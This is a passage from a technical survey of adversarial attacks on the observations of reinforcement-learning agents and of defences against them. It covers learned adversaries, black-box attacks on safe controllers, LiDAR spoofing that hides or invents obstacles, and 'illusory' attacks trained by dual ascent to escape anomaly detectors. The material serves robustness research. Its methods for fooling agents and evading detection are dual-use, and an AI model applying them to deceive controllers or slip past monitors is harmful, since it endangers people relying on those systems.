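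- its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

A formal penalty rules out any ŝ outside B(s). Suppose the braking robot draws its action at random from its probabilities and loses 10 points whenever it drives on. The attacker gains 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 points on average by showing the true observation and about 5.7 by showing the altered one.

The result assumes that the policy depends only on the current observation. If the agent has memory, such as the state of a reward machine, the state of the attacker's decision process must include that memory.

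An attacker can find a strong attack with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network that reads the true state and outputs a shift. They clipped the shift to the budget, gave the victim the shifted state, and rewarded the network with the negative of the victim's reward. The table gives the average score per episode for ordinary agents trained with the PPO algorithm on four simulated robots.

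| Robot | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The Ant and HalfCheetah robots more or less stopped moving under the Robust Sarsa attack and ran backwards under the learned adversary. The learned adversary is a neural network that only approximates the best attack, so the victim's scores under it may still be above the true worst case. Training the adversary doesn't require the victim's gradients, but it does require running the victim for many episodes and seeing its reward each time. Developers can easily do this with their own agents, but an outside attacker would need a copy of the victim.

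### Penalising changes of output

The same theory shows what a defence can aim for. If the agent's action probabilities hardly change within the budget, no attacker can do much damage. Zhang and colleagues make this precise in their 2020 paper:

max [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)).

Here V(s) is the value without an attack. The maximum on the left is over all states s, and the maximum on the right is over all states s and all ŝ in B(s). D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of actions. For the braking robot, D was about 0.12. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward.

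The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two policies can differ in value by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. Its main use is to justify a loss term. During training, the developer searches around each observation for the permitted change that shifts the policy's output the most, and the loss term penalises that shift. For agents with a few discrete actions, the penalty applies when a permitted change could make another action score higher than the best one.

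With this penalty, Zhang and colleagues raised the Humanoid robot's lowest score under their attacks from 884 to 6,074. Its score without an attack also rose, from 5,271 to 6,624. On other robots, the penalty lowered the score without an attack. It made HalfCheetah more robust but cut this score by about half, as the next table shows.

### Training against a learned adversary

A smooth policy can still perform badly under attack. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues computed an exactly optimal policy without a neural network. When an attacker shifted the agent's apparent position by one square, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap.

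In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal from every starting state. In the state-adversarial version, a policy that acts partly at random can beat every policy of that kind, and sometimes no policy is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the attacker always shows the agent a wrong state, reducing the normally optimal policy's reward to zero. The attack has no effect on a policy that acts at random, because that policy ignores its observations.

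Memory also helps if the attacker's rule is fixed, because the agent then faces ordinary partial observability and its past observations and actions carry useful information. In the grid world, a finite-state controller with eight memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect.

These results led Zhang and colleagues to a stronger form of adversarial training. They alternately trained the agent and a learned adversary, each against the latest version of the other, and gave some agents a recurrent network as memory. In the table, "attacked" is the lowest average score under six kinds of attack, including many separately trained adversaries. They trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness.

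| Training method | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Output penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary only | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| All three | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

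Memory helped little unless the agent also trained against an adversary. Combining memory, adversarial training and the output penalty gave the most robust agent on every robot tested, and on these two robots it lost less of the normal score than the output penalty alone. The results also show that a weak attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. The Ant agent with the output penalty scored 4,662 against MAD, close to its normal score, but only 2,511 against the learned adversary.

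### Attacking safe controllers from recordings

Researchers have more recently studied how little an attacker needs to know. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on *safe* reinforcement-learning policies, which maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of steps above a speed limit, below a set level. The attacker has no access to the victim's network and never queries it, but has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching environment in which to train its own models.

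From these the attacker builds three models:

- a score ĉ, trained to be −1 on observations from the safe recordings and +1 on observations from the attacker's own learning agent, so that a high score means "unlike safe behaviour";
- a substitute policy π̂, which is that learning agent after training;
- a model f, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.

At each time step, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises ĉ(f(oₜ, π̂(oₜ + δ))). It takes 25 small gradient steps through its own three models, then sends oₜ + δ to the real controller. The model f receives the true observation oₜ because the attack does not change the state of the world.

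Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated driving and drone tasks and one road-driving simulator, with three budgets for each. The budgets are in raw sensor units, so they are not comparable across tasks. At the largest budget, the average safety cost per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.9 on the road, from 1.1 to 124.8 for a car driving in a circle, and from 0 to 256.1 for a drone flying along a corridor. Reward was a poor warning sign, since it fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 on the road and rose with the budget for the drone.

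The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In 7 of those 12, it also beat two attacks that use the victim's critics. Random noise did more damage in the other three, which were at the smaller budgets on the two corridor tasks. The median attack was about as strong with recordings of another policy trained for the same task as with recordings of the victim.

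A test on a small wheeled robot gave a similar result. The attack drove the robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise of the same size did so in none of 5 runs. Fan and colleagues altered the compressed encoding of the image inside the robot's software, so the test represents an attacker who has broken into the perception program rather than one who fools the camera.

In their comparison of defences, penalties on changes of output did best overall. At ε = 0.10, one version of the penalty cut the circling car's safety cost under attack from 96.8 to 0.8. Adversarial training reduced it only to between 65 and 72, and on the drone corridor the adversarially trained controllers had higher costs than the undefended one (108 to 259, against 65.6). The penalty again reduced the reward, which fell from 1,137 to 553 on the drone corridor even without an attack. Adding noise or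 random behaviour to the recordings before release gave inconsistent protection and sometimes made the attack stronger. A simpler precaution worked well on one task, where cars that a different algorithm had trained to drive more slowly had no safety violations up to ε = 0.10.

### Searching for the strongest attack automatically

Testing with a weak attack can make a fragile agent look robust, and the right attack settings differ from task to task. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for these settings. It targets *world-model* agents, which learn to predict how their environment will develop and use those predictions to choose actions. A false observation can therefore corrupt the agent's predictions as well as its next action.

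WMAttack chooses among up to five existing attack methods and sets the budget, number of steps and other options for each. It starts from settings that worked on tasks where the agent's internal states looked similar. A small language model then proposes new settings based on the results so far. Damage is measured as the drop in score divided by one more than the normal score, so a value near 1 means the agent lost almost all of its score, and a value above 1 means its score became negative.

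WMAttack was tested mainly on an agent called DreamerV3. Its average damage on 26 Atari games was 1.03, compared with 0.45 for random search and 0.50 for an earlier search method based on a language model. Without one game, *PrivateEye*, where the damage was 7.15, the averages are 0.79, 0.41 and 0.42, so WMAttack still does better, but by less. On 20 simulated control tasks, the averages were 0.68, 0.35 and 0.32. However, WMAttack's searches ran about 40% longer than the others on Atari and twice as long on the control tasks.

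The strongest attacks on Atari had budgets of 8/255 to 26/255 per pixel, much larger than the 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020. Six of the 26 attacks also exceeded 20/255, the upper limit that Guo and colleagues give for the search. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from larger changes rather than better settings.

The results also show that changes in the agent's actions are a poor predictor of harm. In *Pong*, the strongest attack changed the agent's preferred action on 32% of steps and destroyed its score. In *Seaquest*, it changed the action on 65% of steps, but the damage was only 0.28. An attack like MAD, which is designed to change the agent's actions as much as possible, would therefore maximize the wrong quantity in a game like *Seaquest*.

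### Attacks on teams of agents

When an attacker alters what some agents in a team observe, the other agents may compensate for the damage. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed the MinMax attack for this situation. The attacker has full access to the policies and critics. It first chooses target actions for the attacked agents, picking those with the highest critic value if the other agents respond in the way that lowers this value the most. It then looks for a small perturbation that leads each attacked agent to take its target action. One version, MinMax-C, uses a critic for safety cost, and the other, MinMax-R, uses a critic for reward.

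Zhu and colleagues compared MinMax with random noise, MAD, and two attacks built for single agents, Max-Cost and Max-Reward, which push an agent towards actions with a high predicted cost or reward. An attacker might want a high reward because a policy under safety limits gives up some reward to stay safe, and pushing it to seek more can make it exceed those limits. The table shows the average safety cost on a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, three of them under attack, and ε = 0.06. Each row is a different training algorithm.

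| Algorithm | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Max-Cost | Max-Reward | MinMax-R | MinMax-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 122.5 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 23.6 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 50.1 | 46.8 |

A MinMax attack has the highest average in every row, but its lead is often small compared with the variation between episodes. With MAPPO-Lag, for example, MinMax-C averages 21.4 (standard deviation 9.6) and Max-Cost averages 18.6 (standard deviation 9.3). With MACPO, random noise does practically the same damage as MinMax-C, but it lowers the reward from 526 to 497, while MinMax-C raises it to 538. Anyone who monitors only the reward would therefore miss the MinMax-C attack.

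Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the added safety cost at a single step. The limit grows in proportion to the attack budget ε and to the square of the number of agents under attack. In their experiments, though, a larger budget did not always do more harm, and with two or three agents under attack the most damaging budget was around 0.06.

### Smoothing, and a defence for robots on a shared grid

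*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines several defences. Four agents share one policy and have to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. Each sees a 5 × 5 window whose three layers show obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. When an attack makes one agent turn the wrong way, it can block its neighbours and jam the whole team.

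Ahmed's basic method attacks 30% of the training samples, using perturbations computed on a frozen copy of an ordinary agent. When the perturbations were computed on the agent being trained, its policy quickly stopped exploring. The method adds Zhang and colleagues' output penalty and a second penalty, for random noise, that takes less compute. It then keeps the version of the agent that does best under attack on a separate set of test episodes.

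An extended method draws on *randomised smoothing*. A smoothed policy adds normally distributed noise to its observation many times and takes the action that comes out most often. If that action has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, then no perturbation with a total length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed policy's choice, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.13. "Length" here is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, not its largest coordinate. Ahmed doesn't use a smoothed policy in operation, because smoothing cut success without an attack to about 65%. Instead, a small loss term during training rewards a larger R, and the finished agent runs without added noise.

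| Training method | Success without attack | Average over 21 attacks | Lowest of the 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training with penalties | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| The same with the smoothing term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

Both methods barely reduced success when there was no attack. But when Ahmed applied the smoothing term after the original agent had been trained, by training a new agent to imitate it, success without an attack fell to 57.5%, probably because the new agent drifted into situations the original had never encountered.

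The lowest figures need some caution. Each comes from 30 episodes with four agents, so 2.5% means 3 of 120 agents reached their goals. Ahmed attributes this result to a single FGSM step at ε = 0.20. But ten steps of PGD at the same budget, repeated from five random starting points, left the ordinary agent with 72.5% success. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Under PGD, the best method reached 82.5%, an improvement of 10 points rather than 75. Ahmed did not test a learned adversary, the kind of attack that had exposed weaknesses in earlier defences.

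The smoothing guarantee also covers only changes far smaller than those made by the attacks. The best method had an average R of 0.141, and each observation has 75 entries. If an attacker shifts every entry equally, this R allows a shift of about 0.016 per entry, less than a tenth of the 0.20 used in the tests. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed version of the policy, which the agents do not use.

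## Blanked sensors and phantom objects

An attacker who ignores any perturbation budget can black out a camera, freeze its picture, or make an obstacle vanish or appear. These attacks are the raw-observation counterparts of blinding and hallucination. Deleting an event shortens the label, but a neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so a missing sensor reading has to be replaced. The replacement may be a zero, the last value received, or a zero with a separate flag that marks the reading as missing. This choice affects how much damage the missing reading does and whether the agent can detect it.

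*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) distinguished between attacks that block an agent's observations and attacks that replace them with false ones, and left defences against both to future research. Most experiments since have used random failures, which give some idea of what a deliberate attacker could do.

### Blackouts and frozen frames

In *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021) corrupted an agent's observation xₜ with a fixed probability at each step. They replaced it with zeros (a blackout), with the previous observation xₜ₋₁ (a frozen frame), or with xₜ plus either random noise or an FGSM perturbation.

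One of their tasks was Cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A score of 195 counts as solving it. The table gives the average score over the four types of damage. DQN is an ordinary deep Q-network, and CIQ (causal inference Q-network) is Yang and colleagues' proposed defence.

| Share of observations altered | DQN | CIQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 195.1 | 195.1 |
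| 10% | 115.0 | 195.1 |
| 20% | 68.9 | 195.1 |
| 30% | 32.3 | 195.0 |
| 40% | 22.8 | 168.2 |
| 50% | 19.1 | 113.1 |

The agents act on their last four observations together, so one false observation can affect up to four decisions. When each observation has a 20% chance of being false, at least one of the four is false 59% of the time. The DQN agents also trained under interference, so their low scores partly reflect the difficulty of learning from damaged observations. The scores don't show how an agent trained on clean observations would perform under attack.

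During training, the simulator gives CIQ a flag for every observation, 1 if damaged and 0 if clean. CIQ learns to predict this flag and has two output networks, one for damaged observations and one for clean ones. In operation it has no true flags, so it uses its own prediction to choose between the networks. At a rate of 20%, CIQ's score fell to 135.1 when Yang and colleagues withheld the true flags during training, and to 150.1 when they removed one of the output networks.

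CIQ recognised blackouts with 100% accuracy and frozen frames with 91%, although at this rate of interference a detector that never reported any would be right 80% of the time. CIQ still scored about 195 under both, compared with 86 for DQN under blackouts and 62 under frozen frames. Accurate detection alone isn't enough to achieve such scores. Under random noise, a DQN with a separate interference detector was as accurate as CIQ, at about 98%, but scored only 147.7. CIQ's protection also depended on training with the right type of interference. An agent trained on blackouts scored 145.7 under frozen frames, and one trained on frozen frames scored 147.1 under blackouts.

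### Dropped frames and what memory recovers

A frozen frame and a delay both give the agent old information. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes a constant delay τ as the agent receiving the state sₜ₋τ instead of sₜ. Unlike a dropped frame, a state delayed this way eventually reaches the agent.

In *OnDeFog*, Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues (2026) dropped between 0 and 90% of frames on three simulated robots. Their agents use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to choose an action from recent observations, actions and the reward still to be earned. The standard version's performance fell sharply as the drop rate rose. OnDeFog's fell more gradually because it was trained with 50% or 80% of frames missing, but at low drop rates it did no better than the standard version and sometimes slightly worse. OnDeFog fills each gap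 with the last frame received and takes the number of consecutive missed frames as an input. An attacker who secretly replayed old frames would not supply that number, so the experiment doesn't cover such an attack.

Memory helps when the agent can predict what happens during a blackout. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tested this on robot air hockey, where the robot has to block shots even if it loses track of the puck. With no blackout, an agent with recurrent memory saved 99.6% of shots and one without memory saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond blackout, the agent with memory saved 96.9% and the one without saved 33.3%. In a separate run, the experimenters erased the agent's memory when the blackout began and changed nothing else. Its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%, so it had been relying on what it remembered of the puck's path. If an attacker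 hid the puck from the start of the shot, the agent would have no observations of that path to remember.

In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) replaced half of all observations with zeros in robot-arm tasks. Their system, which learns to keep a running estimate of the situation, retained 65–80% of its best performance, while the comparison systems retained 10–30%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final training stage used reinforcement learning or imitation of an expert, so the result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

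Other sensors can also limit the loss. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), one agent in a team lost its sound input on half of all steps, and the team's success rate fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%. The agents had both other inputs and memory, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In *Learning to Fly* (2026), a study of drones that follow a target by camera, brief losses of vision had little effect on any controller at the one level tested. Visual noise at the same nominal level did more harm, cutting the reward of the reinforcement-learning controllers by 25–27%.

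The value that replaces a missing reading also matters. An old reading is a good substitute only if little has changed since it was taken. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) removed half of the readings given to models that analyse plasma measurements. Filling the gaps with zeros raised a recurrent network's error by 57%, while repeating the last value barely raised it. These models only make predictions, but in Cartpole the agent must react to a falling pole, and DQN did worse there with repeated observations than with blank ones.

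### Losing one sensor for good

An attacker might instead disable a single sensor and leave it disabled. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *Admissable*, studied an attacker who removes the one reading whose loss hurts the agent most. This is the closest of these experiments to a blinding attack, because the attacker only removes information and chooses what to remove. If vᵤ(π) is the expected return of policy π when reading u is missing, the developer's problem is

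max over π of min over u of vᵤ(π).

The training method hides one reading in each episode. Every 5,000 steps, it measures the agent's average return aᵤ with each reading u missing, then sets the probability of hiding that reading in proportion to 1/(aᵤ − l + ε), where l is a lower bound on the return and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With l = 0, if the agent's average return is 100 without one reading and 1,000 without another, the first is hidden ten times as often as the second.

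Stahlhofen and colleagues compared this method with hiding readings at random on three simulated robots. They measured each agent's return without its most important reading, and their method did better on all three robots. The gap was largest for Ant, which has 105 readings and where the randomly trained agent still failed catastrophically. Random training hides any given reading in only about one Ant episode in a hundred, so the agent gets little practice without it. Averaging the return over the loss of each reading can also obscure the problem. If losing one of the 105 readings reduced the return to zero and losing any other did no harm, the average would fall by less than 1%.

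This attacker removes the same reading throughout the episode, and the agent receives a flag identifying the missing reading. A blinding attacker can instead choose a new target at every step and has no reason to reveal its choice.

An agent can fail even because of a sensor it doesn't need. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) fixed the reading of one uninformative sensor at zero in some tests and at five, a large false value, in others. The performance of agents trained with SAC, a standard algorithm, deteriorated rapidly. Agents trained with random noise on this sensor learned to ignore it. A simple controller that repeated a fixed rhythm and used no sensors was unaffected.

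The agent could also keep learning after the failure. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), the complete loss of one reading reduced reward significantly, and a group of networks that adjusted themselves during operation recovered part of the lost reward.

### Hiding and inventing objects with lasers

Attackers outside the machine can also remove objects from what it perceives or add false ones. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, which driving software groups into objects. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao (2022) used laser spoofing to make the points of real obstacles disappear before the software could process them. In tests with moving vehicles, the attack removed 90% of a target's points with a success rate of 92.7%. This rate measures the removal of points, not how often a vehicle crashed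 or failed to brake. The attack worked against three obstacle detectors (Apollo, Autoware and PointPillars) and two popular defences.

Attackers can also inject false data. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack that its developers also tried on moving vehicles. It can add thousands of false points, but that number describes what the equipment can do and can't be compared with Cao's success rate. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed that an attacker can both add and remove objects with mirrors instead of a laser.

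These experiments mostly test object detectors or complete driving systems, and they don't measure how a reinforcement-learning policy responds. If a policy receives a list of objects from one of these detectors, a successful attack gives it a false observation, but whether it then acts dangerously depends on the policy. If a policy reads the point cloud directly, the success rates against detectors don't apply, though the removal result still shows that an attacker can change the policy's input.

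Separate evidence suggests that such policies depend heavily on good LiDAR data. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) trained agents to reach a goal using LiDAR, then added areas to the map where the readings were noisy. With the largest area, success fell from 87.2% to 51.4% for agents trained with the TD3 algorithm and from 83.0% to 35.2% for those trained with PPO. Training PPO agents with a smaller noisy area raised their success in the largest one to 54.0% but lowered their success without noise to 68.0%. Random noise is much cruder than removing one chosen car, so these figures can't be used to predict the effect of a targeted attack.

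### When a blank looks like an empty scene

A working camera almost never produces an all-zero image, which is probably why CIQ recognised every blackout. A frozen frame is harder to spot because it is a real image from a moment ago, and if nothing is moving, it still matches the scene. A plausible phantom object is even harder to spot because it looks like something the agent has learned to respond to, so a single observation may contain no sign that anything is wrong.

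This advantage disappears when the blank is also a normal reading. Zero, for example, is an ordinary joint angle. If an attacker removes a car's points from a LiDAR scan, that stretch of road looks empty, and the agent can't tell from the scan whether it is clear.

Yang and colleagues give a small example in which the harm can be calculated exactly. A reading x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can decline to bet, or it can bet one point with a chance of winning that depends on x. Suppose this chance is 90% when x = 1 and 42% when x = 0. The bet is then worth 0.8 points on average in the first case and −0.16 in the second, so the agent should bet only when x = 1.

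Now a blackout turns one in five of the 1s into a 0. When the agent reads 0, the true value is 1 with probability

0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1/6,

and the average value of the bet is (5/6)(−0.16) + (1/6)(0.8) = 0. The agent has no reason either to bet or to decline, although the true state always has a clear best action. A flag that marked the blackouts would solve the problem completely. Without one, no amount of training can separate the two kinds of 0, because each reading here is independent of the last and memory is useless.

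### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor can supply the missing evidence. If a camera shows a car where the LiDAR shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. *Seeing is Deceiving* describes defences that compare LiDAR detections with camera or radar data and flag any object that only the LiDAR has found. These defences assume that sensors rarely disagree when they aren't under attack. But a real object may be hard to see in the camera image, so an object that only the LiDAR detects could be real or fake. The mirror attack exploits this ambiguity.

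A system with only two sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide an obstacle but only one to create a phantom. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attacker must fool both to create a phantom but only one to hide an obstacle. A majority vote among three sensors forces the attacker to fool two in either case, as long as one attack can't affect two sensors at once.

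Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, let the agent judge its sensors for itself. Theirs is a world-model agent, so it already has a prediction when each new observation arrives. The agent measures *surprise* as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its estimate after seeing the observation and this prediction,

KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ],

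where hₜ is its memory, xₜ is the combined sensor data and zₜ is its internal description of the current situation. When surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for a subset of sensors that gives less surprise and ignores the others. Zollicoffer and colleagues switch off sensors at random during training so that a missing sensor doesn't itself cause surprise.

In a driving simulator, researchers corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, flicker or delay. The standard agent's score often fell to near or below zero as more sensors failed, while the score of the agent that selected its sensors declined only mildly in most tests. Delayed images hurt every method. At least one sensor always stayed intact, and the simulator provided several bird's-eye maps of the road and traffic, which a real car would not normally have.

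For agents with a single sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues instead had the agent reject any observation that its world model reconstructed unusually badly, and act on its own prediction until a better observation arrived. This worked better than the alternatives they tested, but the prediction gradually drifts from reality. Across all methods, corrupting more frames generally did more harm than corrupting each frame more severely.

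The corruption in these tests was random, but an attacker could exploit the selection rule. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto an empty road and an attacker removes the pedestrian from the LiDAR data. The world model predicted an empty road, so the falsified LiDAR data causes little surprise and the accurate camera image causes a lot. The agent might then ignore the camera. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from the rule, because low surprise shows only that an observation matches the world model's prediction.

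## Observation streams made to look consistent

A world-model agent checks how well each observation fits the earlier ones. If an attacker has falsified those too, the next false observation can fit perfectly. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks based on this principle and measures how often software and people noticed them. Real intruders have used the same method by feeding pre-recorded footage to surveillance cameras. The paper also cites Stuxnet, malware that did something similar to an industrial control panel.

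### How ordinary attacks give themselves away

An attack that chooses each false observation separately can produce a sequence that the real environment never would. Suppose the cart in Cartpole is at 0.10 metres and moving right at 0.5 metres per second. After 0.02 seconds it should be at about 0.11 metres. A reading of 0.02 metres would be plausible on its own, but the cart can't have got there in that time. Under a strong attack of this older kind, a person watching can see the cart appear to jump sideways.

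An agent can make the same check if it has a model p̂ that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. It raises an alarm when

‖oₜ − p̂(oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)‖ > c,

where the threshold c allows for the model's own errors. In an early version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a small neural network as p̂ on episodes without an attack and set c to give a false-alarm rate of 3%.

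A more thorough detector could check that every observation is a possible state of the environment, that each one follows from the last observation and action with the right probability, and that the earlier history adds nothing to this prediction. The third test assumes that the agent would normally observe the whole environment. If the observations pass all three tests, the agent has no statistical grounds for suspecting an attack, even though what it sees may not match the world.

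### A false start that looks normal

Call the sequence of observations and actions in an episode its *trajectory*, h. Let P₀(h) be the probability of a trajectory without an attack and P_ν(h) its probability under the attack ν. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure detectability by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions and require

KL(P₀ ‖ P_ν) = Σₕ P₀(h) ln [P₀(h) / P_ν(h)] ≤ ε.

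Here ε limits the divergence between the two distributions of whole trajectories, not the size of the change to a pixel or sensor reading. An attack within this limit is *ε-illusory*. A *perfect illusory attack* changes what really happens but keeps the two distributions identical, so the divergence is zero.

An example with a robot and a charger shows how this can work. The robot starts one step to the left or right of the charger, with equal probability, and there is a staircase on the far side of each starting square. The robot sees where it is and takes one step towards the charger, which ends the episode.

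The attacker swaps the two starting positions in the agent's observations. When the robot is on the left, the agent sees itself on the right, steps left and falls down the stairs. The attacker then shows it arriving at the charger. The agent therefore sees itself start on the right, step left and reach the charger, as it does in half of all normal episodes. The robot falls every time, but the divergence is zero because the swapped starts are still equally common.

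Counting altered observations, a rough measure of detectability that some experiments use, would rate this attack as highly conspicuous because every observation is false.

Now suppose the robot starts on the left in 60% of episodes. If the attacker always swaps the starts, the agent sees itself on the left only 40% of the time, and a detector with enough episodes will detect the change. The attacker can avoid this by leaving a third of the left starts unswapped. The agent then sees itself on the left in all of the right starts (40% of episodes) and a third of the left starts (20%), which adds up to the usual 60%.

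| Limit ε | Episodes that appear to start on the left | Episodes in which the robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.020 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.081 or more | 40% | 100% |

In the second row, a detector that knew both distributions would need about 150 attacked episodes, on average, before the evidence favoured an attack by 20 to 1. In the third row, it would need about 37. A single episode provides almost no evidence in any row, because every trajectory the agent sees also occurs without an attack.

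The bound doesn't guarantee this last property in general. An attack that behaved normally in 98% of episodes and showed something impossible in the other 2% would also have a divergence of about 0.020.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used a mirror image for their perfect attacks on simulated control tasks. In Cartpole the starting states are distributed symmetrically around zero, so the attacker can reverse the sign of the first observation without making it look unusual. From then on the attacker simulates how the mirrored cart and pole would respond to each of the agent's actions, and shows the agent the result. The agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

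Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect attack. For example, if the robot always started on the left and its movements had no random element, only the true sequence of observations would look normal.

### Training an attack to stay within the limit

When a perfect attack is impossible or does too little damage, the attacker can look for the most harmful attack that keeps the divergence below ε. Franzmeyer and colleagues train it by *dual ascent*, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The attacker tries to maximise

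−(the agent's total reward) − λ (KL(P₀ ‖ P_ν) − ε).

The training repeats a short cycle, starting from an untrained attack policy and a rough guess for λ:

1. Run the finished agent, whose policy stays fixed, and let the attack policy choose its observations based on the true state and the history so far.
2. Estimate the divergence from these runs and average it with recent estimates.
3. Improve the attack policy by reinforcement learning, using the agent's losses as reward and subtracting the penalty.
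4. Raise λ if the average divergence is above ε, and lower it if the divergence is below ε, but never let λ become negative.

If the attack becomes too conspicuous, λ grows until consistency matters more than damage. λ shrinks when the attack is less conspicuous than the limit allows, which puts more weight on damage.

The second step is the difficult one because the attacker may choose each observation based on the whole history, and the agent never sees the true states. Computing the exact probability of a trajectory therefore requires averaging over all the true states that could lie behind it, with another average nested inside for every time step. Franzmeyer and colleagues replace this with a simpler estimate based on one sampled sequence of states. On average, the estimate can only overstate the part of the divergence that the attack controls, so it is conservative.

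In an environment with a single step, they could calculate the divergence exactly. It stayed just under ε until ε reached about 0.11, the divergence the attack reached without any limit. Jain's master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), extended the exact method to two steps. For anything longer, the attacker has to approximate.

The early version of the paper used a simpler penalty with a fixed weight. At each step the attacker's reward was

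−rₜ₊₁ − λ ‖oₜ − p(oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)‖,

where p gives the next observation that the real environment would produce. This rewards an attacker for smooth, physically possible sequences but doesn't check whether they occur with the right frequency.

### Damage and detection in four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on Cartpole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They compared these attacks with the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues and, in Cartpole only, with a *minimum-norm* attack by Kumar and colleagues, which looks for small changes that mislead the agent. The table gives results from the early version, which used the simpler penalty. The budget for changes to the observations was 0.2, after scaling, for every attack except the perfect one, where it was 1.

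| Task | Attack | Agent's average score | Episodes flagged as attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | none | 500.0 | 3.1% |
| | minimum-norm | 18.3 | 95.2% |
| | learned adversary | 9.3 | 99.7% |
| | consistency penalty | 9.0 | 3.7% |
| | perfect illusory | 30.1 | 3.1% |
| Pendulum | none | −189.4 | 3.2% |
| | learned adversary | −1,387.0 | 97.7% |
| | consistency penalty | −1,170.1 | 4.9% |
| | perfect illusory | −1,204.8 | 3.6% |
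| HalfCheetah | none | 2,594.6 | 3.1% |
| | learned adversary | −1,643.8 | 97.1% |
| | consistency penalty | −178.9 | 4.7% |
| | perfect illusory | 5.9 | 3.3% |

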